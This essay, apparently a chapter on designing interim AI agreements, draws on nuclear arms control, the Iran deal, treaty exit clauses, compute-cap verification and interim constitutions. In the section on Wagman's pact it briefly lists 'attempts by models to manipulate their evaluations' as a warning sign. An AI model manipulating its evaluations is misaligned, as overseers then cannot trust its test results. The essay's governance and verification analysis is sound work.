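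## Verification and the right to withdraw

Governments that have agreed on when to loosen a limit also need verification, which means checking whether the others are keeping to it. They also need time to react if one of them leaves. A notice period gives them that time, and it runs from a party's announcement that it is leaving to the end of its obligations.

Parties depend on checks to detect cheating, because a party that cheats gives no warning. When a party withdraws openly, the checks have to continue during the notice period, or that party could begin the forbidden work on the day it gives notice.

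### Detection has to come before breakout succeeds

Suppose a secret breakout needs eight months to produce a decisive lead. Inspectors discover it after one month, and the other parties need five more to agree on what they have seen and respond effectively, perhaps by restarting their own programs. They have two months to spare. In general, detection and response together must take less time than the breakout.

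A capability jump can defeat verification even if nobody gets better at hiding. Suppose better training methods cut the breakout time to four months. The inspectors would work as well as before, but the response would come two months too late.

If a party leaves openly, the others learn of it at once and have the notice period plus the breakout time to respond. With four months' notice and a four-month breakout, they have eight months and need only five. But if the leaver starts work undetected on the first day of the notice period, the notice adds no time and the others have only four months.

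### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests had become a political issue around the world. On March 31 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own planned tests. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 control posts on land, plus ten ships, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union also stopped testing.

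All three countries hurried to test before the talks. The Soviet Union then tested twice more, on November 1 and 3. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would not resume testing for the time being. None of the three carried out another announced test for 34 months.

The moratorium consisted of parallel public statements. It had no common text, no inspectors and no agreed notice period. Each side decided for itself what counted as a test, and scientists at Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields that the US government did not classify as tests.

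The commitments soon loosened. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year. In December Eisenhower announced that the United States would then consider itself free to resume testing, though it would give advance notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union warned that French tests might force it to resume.

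Meanwhile the treaty talks stalled over inspection. New American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The United States wanted about 20 on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly at the end of August and held the first test on September 1. It conducted more than 50 tests in about nine weeks, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

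The United States did not need inspectors to learn that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, but it lacked time to respond because Khrushchev's scientists had been preparing for weeks before the announcement. A requirement to give even three months' notice would have removed much of that head start, if the Soviet Union had honored it.

In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, on which the inspection talks had failed. The treaty was verifiable partly because it left out these tests, which were hard to verify. Testing moved underground and continued for decades. The treaty also required three months' notice of withdrawal.

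### The Joint Plan of Action with Iran

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, which was to run for six months from January 20, 2014, while they negotiated a final settlement. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%. It would also dilute half of its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% and convert the rest into an oxide that is harder to enrich further. Reaching nearly 20% takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade. Iran would install no more centrifuges and would halt the main work on its reactor at Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the two enrichment plants every day.

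In return, the six powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and car manufacturing, and promised no new nuclear-related sanctions. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress with the dilution. The most damaging sanctions, on oil and banking, stayed in place.

Either side could reverse most of its concessions. Iran kept its centrifuges and could have resumed higher enrichment fairly quickly, and the powers could have restored the sanctions. The powers could not take back money already released, but they could stop the next instalment. A party that broke the deal would therefore gain little before the other side responded.

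The parties missed their first deadline and extended the plan by four months in July 2014. In November they extended it again, to the end of June 2015. Iran continued to receive the same amount, about $700 million a month, so neither side had to renegotiate the payments for each extension. Also in November 2014, inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge. The United States objected, and Iran stopped.

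After several extensions of a few days each, the parties concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on July 14, 2015. The interim plan stayed in force until January 2016, when Iran had carried out the first steps of the new agreement and the powers lifted the main nuclear sanctions. It lasted two years instead of six months, but the new agreement replaced it as planned.

The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The main limits were to last 10 to 15 years.

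In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The agreement had no withdrawal clause, so there was no notice period. Companies had 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran before US sanctions returned. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year, then broke them in stages, and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

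### What the contrast proves

The uninspected moratorium lasted 34 months and the inspected plan lasted 24, so their lengths don't show that inspection made the difference. The moratorium was less durable in the sense used here because it ended before the test ban that was meant to replace it.

The two cases also differ in too many other ways for us to isolate the effect of inspection. Iran was a much weaker party under heavy sanctions, and it received money for each month it complied. The Soviet Union was not paid for its restraint, and by 1961 it was in a crisis over Berlin. The Iran talks also had an agreed outline by April 2015, while the test-ban negotiators were still far apart on inspections when the moratorium collapsed.

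The cases support three narrower conclusions. Inspection helped the Iran negotiators deal with a dispute over the new centrifuge before it could derail the talks. The resumption of Soviet tests shows that immediate detection is not enough when the other side needs months to respond. The 2015 agreement shows that verifying a country's compliance may not persuade its rival to stay.

### How treaties let members leave

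A right to leave can make an agreement easier to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes such a right as insurance in case other members leave or circumstances change. A long notice period makes it harder for a member to leave suddenly for its own advantage.

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements. Helfer (2012) reports in *Terminating Treaties* that 60% of them had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods are twelve and six months. A member stays bound during the notice period and can change its mind before it ends.

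States withdraw from treaties more often than people tend to assume. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in a small share of treaties, since only 191 of 5,416 agreements had ever had one.

Some treaties also have a waiting period, during which no member may give notice. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Koremenos's finding that longer notice periods are more likely in treaties with enforcement problems, and longer waiting periods in treaties with commitment problems. The Paris Agreement on climate change required a three-year wait and then a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the country was out for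 107 days. A waiting period could let an AI agreement outlast a temporary political mood, but few governments would accept being unable to leave for several years when the technology can change so much within a year.

#### The United States and the ABM Treaty

Arms control treaties often require a member to give reasons for withdrawing. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The departing side had to state its reasons, but the other side did not have to accept them.

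President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, and construction of interceptor silos in Alaska began two days later. Russia called the decision a mistake but reacted calmly, and in May 2002 the two countries signed a new treaty on reducing their deployed warheads. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, which had not entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

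Six months was enough partly because the new defenses posed little threat to Russia. A few dozen interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads, and a larger system would have taken many years to build. The notice period would have mattered much more if the United States could have gained a decisive advantage by the end of 2002.

#### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause that requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 after a dispute over inspections, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The notice period gave American diplomats time to open talks, which led in 1994 to a freeze on the country's plutonium program.

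The freeze broke down in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Finke notes that many governments, including that of the United States, do not accept that the withdrawal was lawful. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

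A drafter could close this loophole by stating that a suspended notice restarts from zero. But the other countries had almost four years between the expulsion of the inspectors and the test, and still failed to stop it. A longer notice period would not have helped without a better response.

### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a compute cap, based on how fast a country could build a data center. In the scenario Finke considers, a country outside the agreement was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build facilities for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of any frontier data center took about four. Four months would be a fairly short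 notice period, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's data.

This reasoning protects the member that wants to leave, so it sets a maximum notice period. If the notice period is longer than the outsider's construction time, the member remains bound while the outsider trains its model. The remaining members need a minimum notice period, because they use it to prepare for an unrestrained rival. That minimum may exceed the maximum. If they need six months to respond and the leaver needs one month to break out after withdrawing, four months' notice gives them five months in total, which is one month too few.

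Finke assumes that members cannot prevent or predict the outsider's growth. If monitoring gave members several months' warning that the outsider was gathering chips, they could give notice of withdrawal earlier. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Leaving would then violate the agreement, but a powerful government could still leave.

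#### If construction gets faster

If the outsider can build in two months, a member that gives notice on the day construction begins will still be bound for two months after the outsider is ready. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall, particularly if the smallest data center the agreement restricts is easy to build.

A low cap makes this likely. At the earlier rate of 10²² calculations a week for 16 H100 chips, 1,000 of them would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ in about 11 days. Such a cluster needs roughly a megawatt, a thousandth of the power of a gigawatt center, and might fit into an existing building. Four months could then be much too long for a member that fears an outsider, so that period suits a cap near today's frontier much better than a low one.

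#### If no construction is needed

A member that leaves can switch data centers from running its existing models to training new ones as soon as its obligations end. The other members have only the notice period and the length of the training run to respond.

Progress in algorithms also requires no construction. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it slightly more than doubles in four months, which the parties could probably tolerate. A sudden advance is more dangerous, because an outsider could move ahead using the chips it already has. The members would see no new building site, so they might not discover that they had a reason to give notice until the new model appeared.

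A shorter notice period would help a member that wants to catch up, but it would give the other members less warning if that member were trying to break out. It may be better to treat the two cases separately. The agreement could let all members suspend the cap together, within days, if inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider had exceeded it. A member that wanted to leave for any other reason would have to wait longer.

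Inspection could also continue after a member leaves. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep inspectors in a departing member's data centers for another year. The member could still expel them, as North Korea did, but the expulsion would be a clear warning.

### What inspectors can check in AI

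*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent forbidden work on the chips they monitor, make sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and find the existing chips that are elsewhere.

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data center, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

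Declared data centers are also manageable, at least technically. Inspectors could watch the hardware, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could shut the facility down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under such scrutiny to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for declared data centers, but less so for hidden ones.

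#### Hidden chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The facilities in Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers hold only about 15% of the total, though Epoch AI did not try to find smaller ones.

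Satellites can help detect large data centers. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public analysis, but it did not test deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

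At the earlier rate, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ calculations, about the scale of today's largest training runs, in 16 weeks. Inspectors would have to find the site, and governments would have to act, within that time. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the same site could exceed the limit in about a day, so inspectors would have almost no chance of detecting the run while it was under way. Enforcing a low cap therefore depends on accounting for nearly all chips before the cap takes effect.

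Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden capacity is the first of the three tasks to fail as violations require less computing power. Chip tracking holds up better because it follows each chip individually. If governments introduced tracking now, even without agreeing on a cap, fewer chips would be unaccounted for when they wanted to impose one.

#### Algorithms and internal use

Research on better algorithms is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers have to test many ideas at a larger scale to learn whether they work in frontier models, and those tests are easier to detect.

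Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help, including protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors, and automated review of a company's code. Some have strong precedents, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents look weaker in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

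Scher explicitly speculates that making such research illegal could cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. This estimate mostly concerns human researchers, who risk prison and may report colleagues. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to find, although inspectors could monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

Checking how a company uses its own models is also difficult. The company may use the same data center to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments for its next model in the afternoon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's computing clusters and the outside world. The records would provide raw evidence for later checks, but someone would still have to determine whether the work behind the traffic was allowed. Work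 that stays inside a cluster might leave little trace in them.

In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support technology for pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In November a group of American, Chinese and European researchers set out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms differ in maturity and still need testing. For now, governments could verify a limit on large training runs at declared sites much more confidently than a general halt to AI progress.

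### A pact that works without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or agreement on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop if those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research done by AI, attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual growth in chip use.

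The agreement could work with imperfect verification, as long as the chance of being caught and the penalty for cheating were high enough to make compliance the better choice. Suppose that, compared with complying, a country would gain 10 from undetected cheating and lose 5 if caught. Cheating would then leave it worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeded two-thirds. Many agreements could meet this standard, and neither side would have to trust the other's intentions.

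However, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from it. If successful cheating would gain the country 100, the chance of detection has to exceed about 95%. A country that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might also doubt that anyone could punish it afterwards. Wagman's approach therefore works best if the brakes apply early, while the possible gains from cheating are modest and the other side can still respond.

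Most of Wagman's warning signs are also hard to observe from outside. Satellites and sales records may reveal a surge in chip use, but only someone with access to a laboratory can tell how much of its research is done by AI. Independent evaluators placed inside companies could supply some of this information, but Wagman points out that they would not let Beijing or Washington see what the other country's laboratories are doing in secret.

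Close inspection also exposes secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead. Automated code review might help by reporting only whether a company had broken a rule, but both governments would have to trust the reviewing system. A pact can reduce the need to trust a rival, but both sides must still accept the equipment and inspectors.

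US-China diplomacy on AI is at an early stage. China presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the United States issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel could speed up the response to a suspected violation, but it does not let either side inspect the other's data centers.

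## What interim governments and constitutions show

Arms agreements leave each party with its own government and army. When a dictatorship falls or a civil war ends, the rivals have to share one state while they work out how to run it, and one of them usually commands most of the soldiers. In the meantime, a temporary government has to run the country. The political scientists Yossi Shain and Juan Linz note in their 1992 article *The Role of Interim Governments* that such governments influence the new constitution, the economy and the future role of the armed forces, although they have no democratic mandate until free elections take place.

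### Four kinds of interim government

In their book *Between States* (1995), Shain and Linz distinguish four kinds of interim government by who is in charge.

They are most wary of governments led by the opposition after the old regime has fallen. Such a government has no organized rival to restrain it, so it can put off elections in the name of the revolution, and its radicals may push its moderates aside. In Iran in 1979, a moderate provisional government resigned after nine months and left the clerics in control. Arato (2004) likewise argues in *Interim Imposition* that a provisional government with no legal checks is far more likely than an elected assembly to become a permanent dictatorship. But this path can also lead to democracy, as it did in Portugal after the 1974 revolution.

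In a power-sharing government, former enemies rule together, as they did in Liberia after its civil war ended in 2003. Each side can watch the others, and all have something to lose if the transition fails. The danger is that one side keeps enough force to take over the whole government.

A caretaker government consists of people from the old regime who stay in office until an election. *Between Breakdown and the Ballot* (2026), a guide from the election-support organization IFES, gives the example of Spain under Adolfo Suárez in 1976–77. Caretakers can keep the state running and reassure nervous officers, but they can also protect themselves. Argentina's generals granted themselves an amnesty shortly before the 1983 election, and the new Congress annulled it within weeks of taking office.

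The fourth kind is an international administration, usually run by the United Nations. A chapter of *Between States* says it is only for conflicts so bitter that none of the other three is possible, and in which many groups have weapons but none has a monopoly. The UN supervised Cambodia this way in 1992 and 1993 and held an election. The party of the prime minister, Hun Sen, came second but still controlled most of the army and police, so it forced its way into a coalition. In 1997 Hun Sen removed his coalition partner in a coup.

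These claims rest on case studies, and countries do not choose their type of interim government at random. A caretaker government is possible only where the old regime is still fairly strong and willing to leave, and those conditions may explain its results better than the form of government does. The four types also classify governments by who holds office, but in Cambodia the outcome depended on who controlled the armed forces.

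Existing AI arrangements fit the types fairly well. The accord six AI companies signed in September 2026 resembles a caretaker government, because the companies that build the models also run most of the checks on them. The US-China council in the MIRI draft would be a form of power-sharing.

### The case for temporary constitutions

The legal scholar Ozan Varol defines a temporary constitution as one that "lapses at its expiration date unless re-enacted" (quoted in Albert 2013, *New Scholarship Review*). Opponents of a constitutional rule usually have to gather a large majority to remove it. An expiry date shifts this burden to the rule's supporters, as it does for ordinary laws. If a constitution is called temporary but has no expiry date, like West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, the burden stays with opponents.

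Varol (2016), in *Constituciones temporales*, the Spanish version of the essay, gives four advantages of temporary constitutions. Drafters can correct mistakes and reach agreement more easily, which is also true of temporary laws and treaties. They also avoid binding later generations to solutions for problems that have passed. Finally, they can wait for passions to cool, since people who write a constitution just after a war or revolution tend to give too much weight to the latest danger. Jackson, in *What's in a Name*, also doubts that a country coming out of conflict can create a lasting constitution in one attempt.

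Varol's example of a temporary rule for a temporary problem is Portugal's constitution of 1976. It gave the officers who had overthrown the dictatorship a role in guarding the new democracy and forbade all amendments for six years. When the ban ended in 1982, a coalition of parties won the necessary two-thirds majority and put the armed forces under civilian control. It probably helped that everyone, including the officers, had known the date for six years, though the officers could still have resisted.

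Varol also considers three objections:

- **Instability.** James Madison thought that rewriting the constitution every generation would encourage factions. Varol replies that people do not build long-term plans on a rule they know will lapse, but accepts that basic institutions should not have expiry dates. If the article that creates the courts lapses, there are no courts.
- **Cost.** Drafters have to do the work twice. Varol expects the first round to be cheaper because less is at stake, and the second to be better informed.
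- **Carelessness.** Drafters may accept a bad rule because someone will fix it later. Senator Russ Feingold said of the PATRIOT Act that a measure too bad to adopt for more than two years is perhaps too bad to adopt at all.

The objection about carelessness seems the most serious for AI, because the later correction may come after a capability jump, or never. Varol's evidence against another technique, leaving a constitution's hard questions to ordinary legislation, adds to the concern. Brazil's 1988 constitution required 314 entirely new laws, and the legislature never settled many of the controversial points. Iraq's parliament took five years to pass a basic election law. An AI treaty that postponed setting the conditions for its relaxation would depend on the same kind of follow-up work.

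The point about basic institutions also applies to AI. A compute cap can have an expiry date, but the inspectorate that enforces it should probably outlast the cap, since any rule that replaces it would also need inspectors.

### South Africa's two-stage deal

By the early 1990s, South Africa's white-minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, agreed that the country needed a new constitution but disagreed about who should write it. According to *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Constitutional Court of South Africa, 1996), the government and other minority groups were willing to give up power but insisted on helping to design the new system first. The liberation movements replied that only elected representatives had the right to design it.

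South Africa's negotiators wrote an interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), which took effect on April 27, 1994, as the country held its first election open to all races. The two houses of the new Parliament then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly to write the final text. Under the interim constitution, that text had to comply with 34 Constitutional Principles on matters such as fundamental rights, the separation of powers and the position of the provinces. Nobody could amend the principles.

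The Assembly had two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority. The ANC held 312 of its 490 seats, 15 short of the 327 it needed to act alone. If the Assembly got stuck, the procedure was as follows:

1. A draft that had majority support but not two-thirds went to a panel of five independent experts, who had 30 days to suggest changes.
2. If the experts agreed unanimously on a new version, the Assembly voted on it, again with a two-thirds rule.
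3. If that failed, a simple majority could choose a draft. Once the Constitutional Court had approved it, it went to a referendum, where it needed 60% of the votes.
4. If the referendum failed or the two years ran out, the president had to dissolve Parliament and call an election. The new Assembly would have one year and would need only 60%.

This default outcome put pressure on both sides. The ANC had won almost 63% of the vote in 1994, so the smaller parties could expect to lose their veto if they held out too long. The ANC might have gained from waiting, but it would have had to risk an election or a referendum, and it could not have gained much because the principles would also have bound the later text.

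The Assembly adopted a text on May 8, 1996, as the two years were ending, with about 86% of its members in favor. That March it had used the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* to change the deadlock procedure so that a draft that failed at the last moment could still go to the experts.

#### The refusal

On September 6 the Constitutional Court refused to certify the text. It found that most of the text complied with the principles, but that it made amendment too easy, did not entrench fundamental rights, and gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution. The judges called the question about the provinces the hardest in the case and admitted that their answer was partly subjective.

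The Assembly passed a corrected text on October 11. The Court approved it on December 4, in its *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), and the final constitution took effect in February 1997. The Court's earlier refusal delayed the process by only a few months. The interim constitution stayed in force throughout, so the judges could reject the first text without leaving the country ungoverned.

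#### Which fear each device addressed

| Device | Fear |
|---|---|
| Elected Assembly | An unelected government would dictate the terms of majority rule |
| Fixed principles | The elected majority would write whatever it liked |
| Two-thirds rule | The ANC would pass a text alone |
| Deadline and deadlock procedure | The minority would block a final text and keep the interim deal |
| Certification by the Court | The majority would ignore the principles or interpret them away |
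| Guaranteed cabinet seats until 1999 | The old rulers would lose all influence overnight |
| Promise of amnesty for political crimes | Soldiers and police would go to prison once they gave up power |

Under the cabinet rule, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim ministries in proportion to its size. A party with at least 80 seats could also name a deputy president. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, qualified for both. It left the cabinet in mid-1996, soon after the Assembly adopted a constitutional text that did not require power-sharing after 1999. The transition continued without it, probably because most of the other safeguards did not depend on who sat in the cabinet.

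### How typical South Africa was

Zulueta-Fülscher counts 21 interim constitutions that had ended by 2015. Eighteen led to a final constitution and three to another interim one. The count records only which document replaced which, not whether the interim arrangement succeeded, so even Rwanda's Arusha Accords are listed as having led to a final constitution.

Interim constitutions have had less success in securing peace. Of the 18 to 20 countries that adopted one during or after an armed conflict, 14 fell back into conflict or never got out of it. About a third of the interim constitutions set no deadline for a final constitution, and about a fifth of the deadlines that existed were missed. Among the countries that missed theirs, which include Chad, Libya and Yemen, only Nepal avoided war. Weak or divided states are likely both to miss deadlines and to fall into war, so the missed deadlines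 may not have caused the wars.

The interim constitutions that had ended lasted 3.5 years on average. South Africa's took a little under three.

### Nepal: eight years of extensions

Nepal adopted its interim constitution in 2007, after a ten-year war between the state and Maoist rebels. An elected assembly of 601 members had two years to write the final one. It extended the deadline four times. In November 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the next extension had to be the last, and the assembly's term ended in May 2012 without one. A second assembly also missed its deadline, in early 2015. That April an earthquake killed almost 9,000 people. The main parties reached a deal within weeks, and the constitution followed in September.

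Members of Nepal's first assembly had a reason to delay, since each extension kept them in their seats. South Africa's Assembly could also have changed its deadline by a two-thirds vote, so the two countries differed less in their formal rules than in what members stood to lose. South African members would keep their seats until 1999 if they finished on time, but would face an early election if they failed. Nepal also had no agreed principles for dividing the country into provinces, the most divisive question.

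The peace held through all of this. Neither army had won the war. About 19,000 Maoist fighters lived in camps under UN monitoring, with most of their weapons in locked containers, and the state's army locked up a similar number of weapons. The Maoists also shared power, having become the largest party in the first assembly.

The arrangement worked less well for people outside it. The Madhesi, who live in the southern plains, protested against the interim constitution as soon as it appeared and won a promise of federalism. In 2015 they rejected the new provincial boundaries. More than 40 people died in the unrest, and a blockade at the Indian border caused months of shortages.

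Nepal took eight years to replace its interim constitution, but the arrangement was fairly durable because it kept the former enemies from fighting until the replacement was ready. An interim AI agreement would probably need to be replaced sooner.

### Sudan: a coup before the handover

In April 2019, after months of protests, Sudan's generals removed President Omar al-Bashir. In August they signed a transitional charter with a coalition of civilian groups. An eleven-member council would act as head of state for 39 months, chaired by a general for the first 21 and a civilian for the last 18, and elections would follow. In October 2020 a peace agreement with several rebel groups restarted the 39-month period and delayed the handover to a civilian chair.

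*Interim Governments*, published in November 2020 by IFIT, an institute that advises on political transitions, named Sudan among recent cases in which an interim government could serve as a bridge. On October 25, 2021, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's ruling council, dissolved the council and detained the prime minister. Civilians had expected to take over leadership of the council within weeks.

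The generals had kept almost everything they needed for a coup. They chose the ministers of defense and the interior, and the charter left military reform to the military. The legislature that the charter promised never met, and the authorities never set up the constitutional court, so no judge could rule on a violation. The charter also didn't settle how the army would absorb the Rapid Support Forces, a powerful paramilitary group, and the two went to war in April 2023.

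The timing fits the commitment problem. A civilian chair would have been better placed to investigate the killing of more than 100 protesters in June 2019 and to take over companies the military controlled. Civilians could promise to be lenient, but the generals had little reason to believe the promise would last once the generals had lost power. Delay suited them as long as they held the chair, but a coup became the better option when the handover came close.

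South Africa's old rulers faced a similar loss, also on a known date. They could expect cabinet seats, an amnesty and a new court with good reason to protect the agreement. But the country was also isolated and under economic pressure, and its generals mostly obeyed the politicians. With only three cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the design of the agreements.

### When the strongest AI developer plays the army

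In an AI agreement, the party with the strongest systems could be in the position of Sudan's army. A vote by the other members cannot stop it from leaving, and it may gain from every month of delay. In an agreement between countries, that party would probably be the United States or China. Within a country, it might be a company, although the government would still have the police and the courts.

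The AI version of this problem could be harder in two ways. Sudan's army was about as strong in 2021 as it had been in 2019, but an AI developer may be much stronger at the end of an agreement than at the start. An army also needs thousands of soldiers to follow orders, and some may refuse. A developer whose AI systems do most of the work would need fewer people to cooperate.

#### Principles fixed in advance

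South Africa's principles limited how much the losing side could lose. The SALT I agreement offered no such protection, because it declared that the interim limits would not prejudice any later terms.

Such principles could help with the capability jump in the earlier worked example. There, the rival preferred to break out because the leader could credibly leave it benefits worth only 2.8 after the jump. Suppose a principle guaranteed the rival a third of all later benefits, worth 3.33. With the whole of the first period's benefit added, the rival would get 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4, exactly what it could get by breaking out, so the deal could barely hold. The leader would then receive 6.67 by complying and 7.2 by breaking out, so the principle would last only if the leader faced a penalty of more than about 0.53 for breaking it. Protecting an equal split would take a much larger penalty of 2.2.

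A treaty that promises a later one, such as the philosopher William MacAskill's draft interim agreement for advanced AI, could include principles of this kind. They might guarantee every member a share of the medical and economic benefits, or rule out exemptions from inspection. Numerical limits would make poor principles, because better training methods would soon make them outdated. The Constitutional Court of South Africa said that the country's constitutional principles should not be read "with technical rigidity". Flexible reading helps a text survive changes that its drafters did not foresee, but it also gives whoever interprets the text a lot of power.

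#### An independent certifier

The Court only compared one document with another and had no authority to judge whether the Assembly's political choices were wise. An AI certifier with the same task would check whether a proposed successor treaty complied with the agreed principles. This would be much easier than certifying that a model is safe, because the certifier would not need access to secret models.

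The larger problem is getting the parties to obey a certifier's rulings. South Africa's parties helped decide how its judges would be appointed, and the ANC had to keep dealing with the Court afterward. But the United States rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling in favor of Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. A certifier could therefore work quite well inside a country, where a court can order a company to stop, but between the leading AI powers it could mostly make a violation public and harder to excuse.

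A certifier also needs the old rules to stay in force while it decides. If a compute cap expired in the meantime, each refusal would leave developers without limits for a period, which would put the certifier under strong pressure to accept a bad text.

#### Including those who could wreck the deal

Shortly before the 1994 election, South Africa's negotiators added a 34th principle, which left room for communities to seek self-determination. It helped persuade Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces with many armed supporters, to contest the election instead of fighting it. The ANC gave up little by accepting the principle, and Viljoen's party won nine seats. The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose supporters had fought deadly clashes with the ANC's for years, joined the election only a week before the vote. It later walked out of the Assembly but kept its ministers in the cabinet.

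Elsewhere, groups that had little say in the terms fought them. Zulueta-Fülscher finds that Iraq's tight deadlines in 2004 and 2005 largely shut out the Sunni community and turned many Sunnis against the process. In Yemen, the Houthi rebels rejected a plan to divide the country into six provinces and stepped up the war.

Giving powerful groups a role in an interim government is not enough to make it last. The generals who ended Sudan's transition were members of its ruling council, but they also kept sole control of the army. The equivalent for AI would be to give the leading developers a vote on the rules while they alone could see what was running in their data centers. It would be safer to give developers a vote only if they accept inspections.

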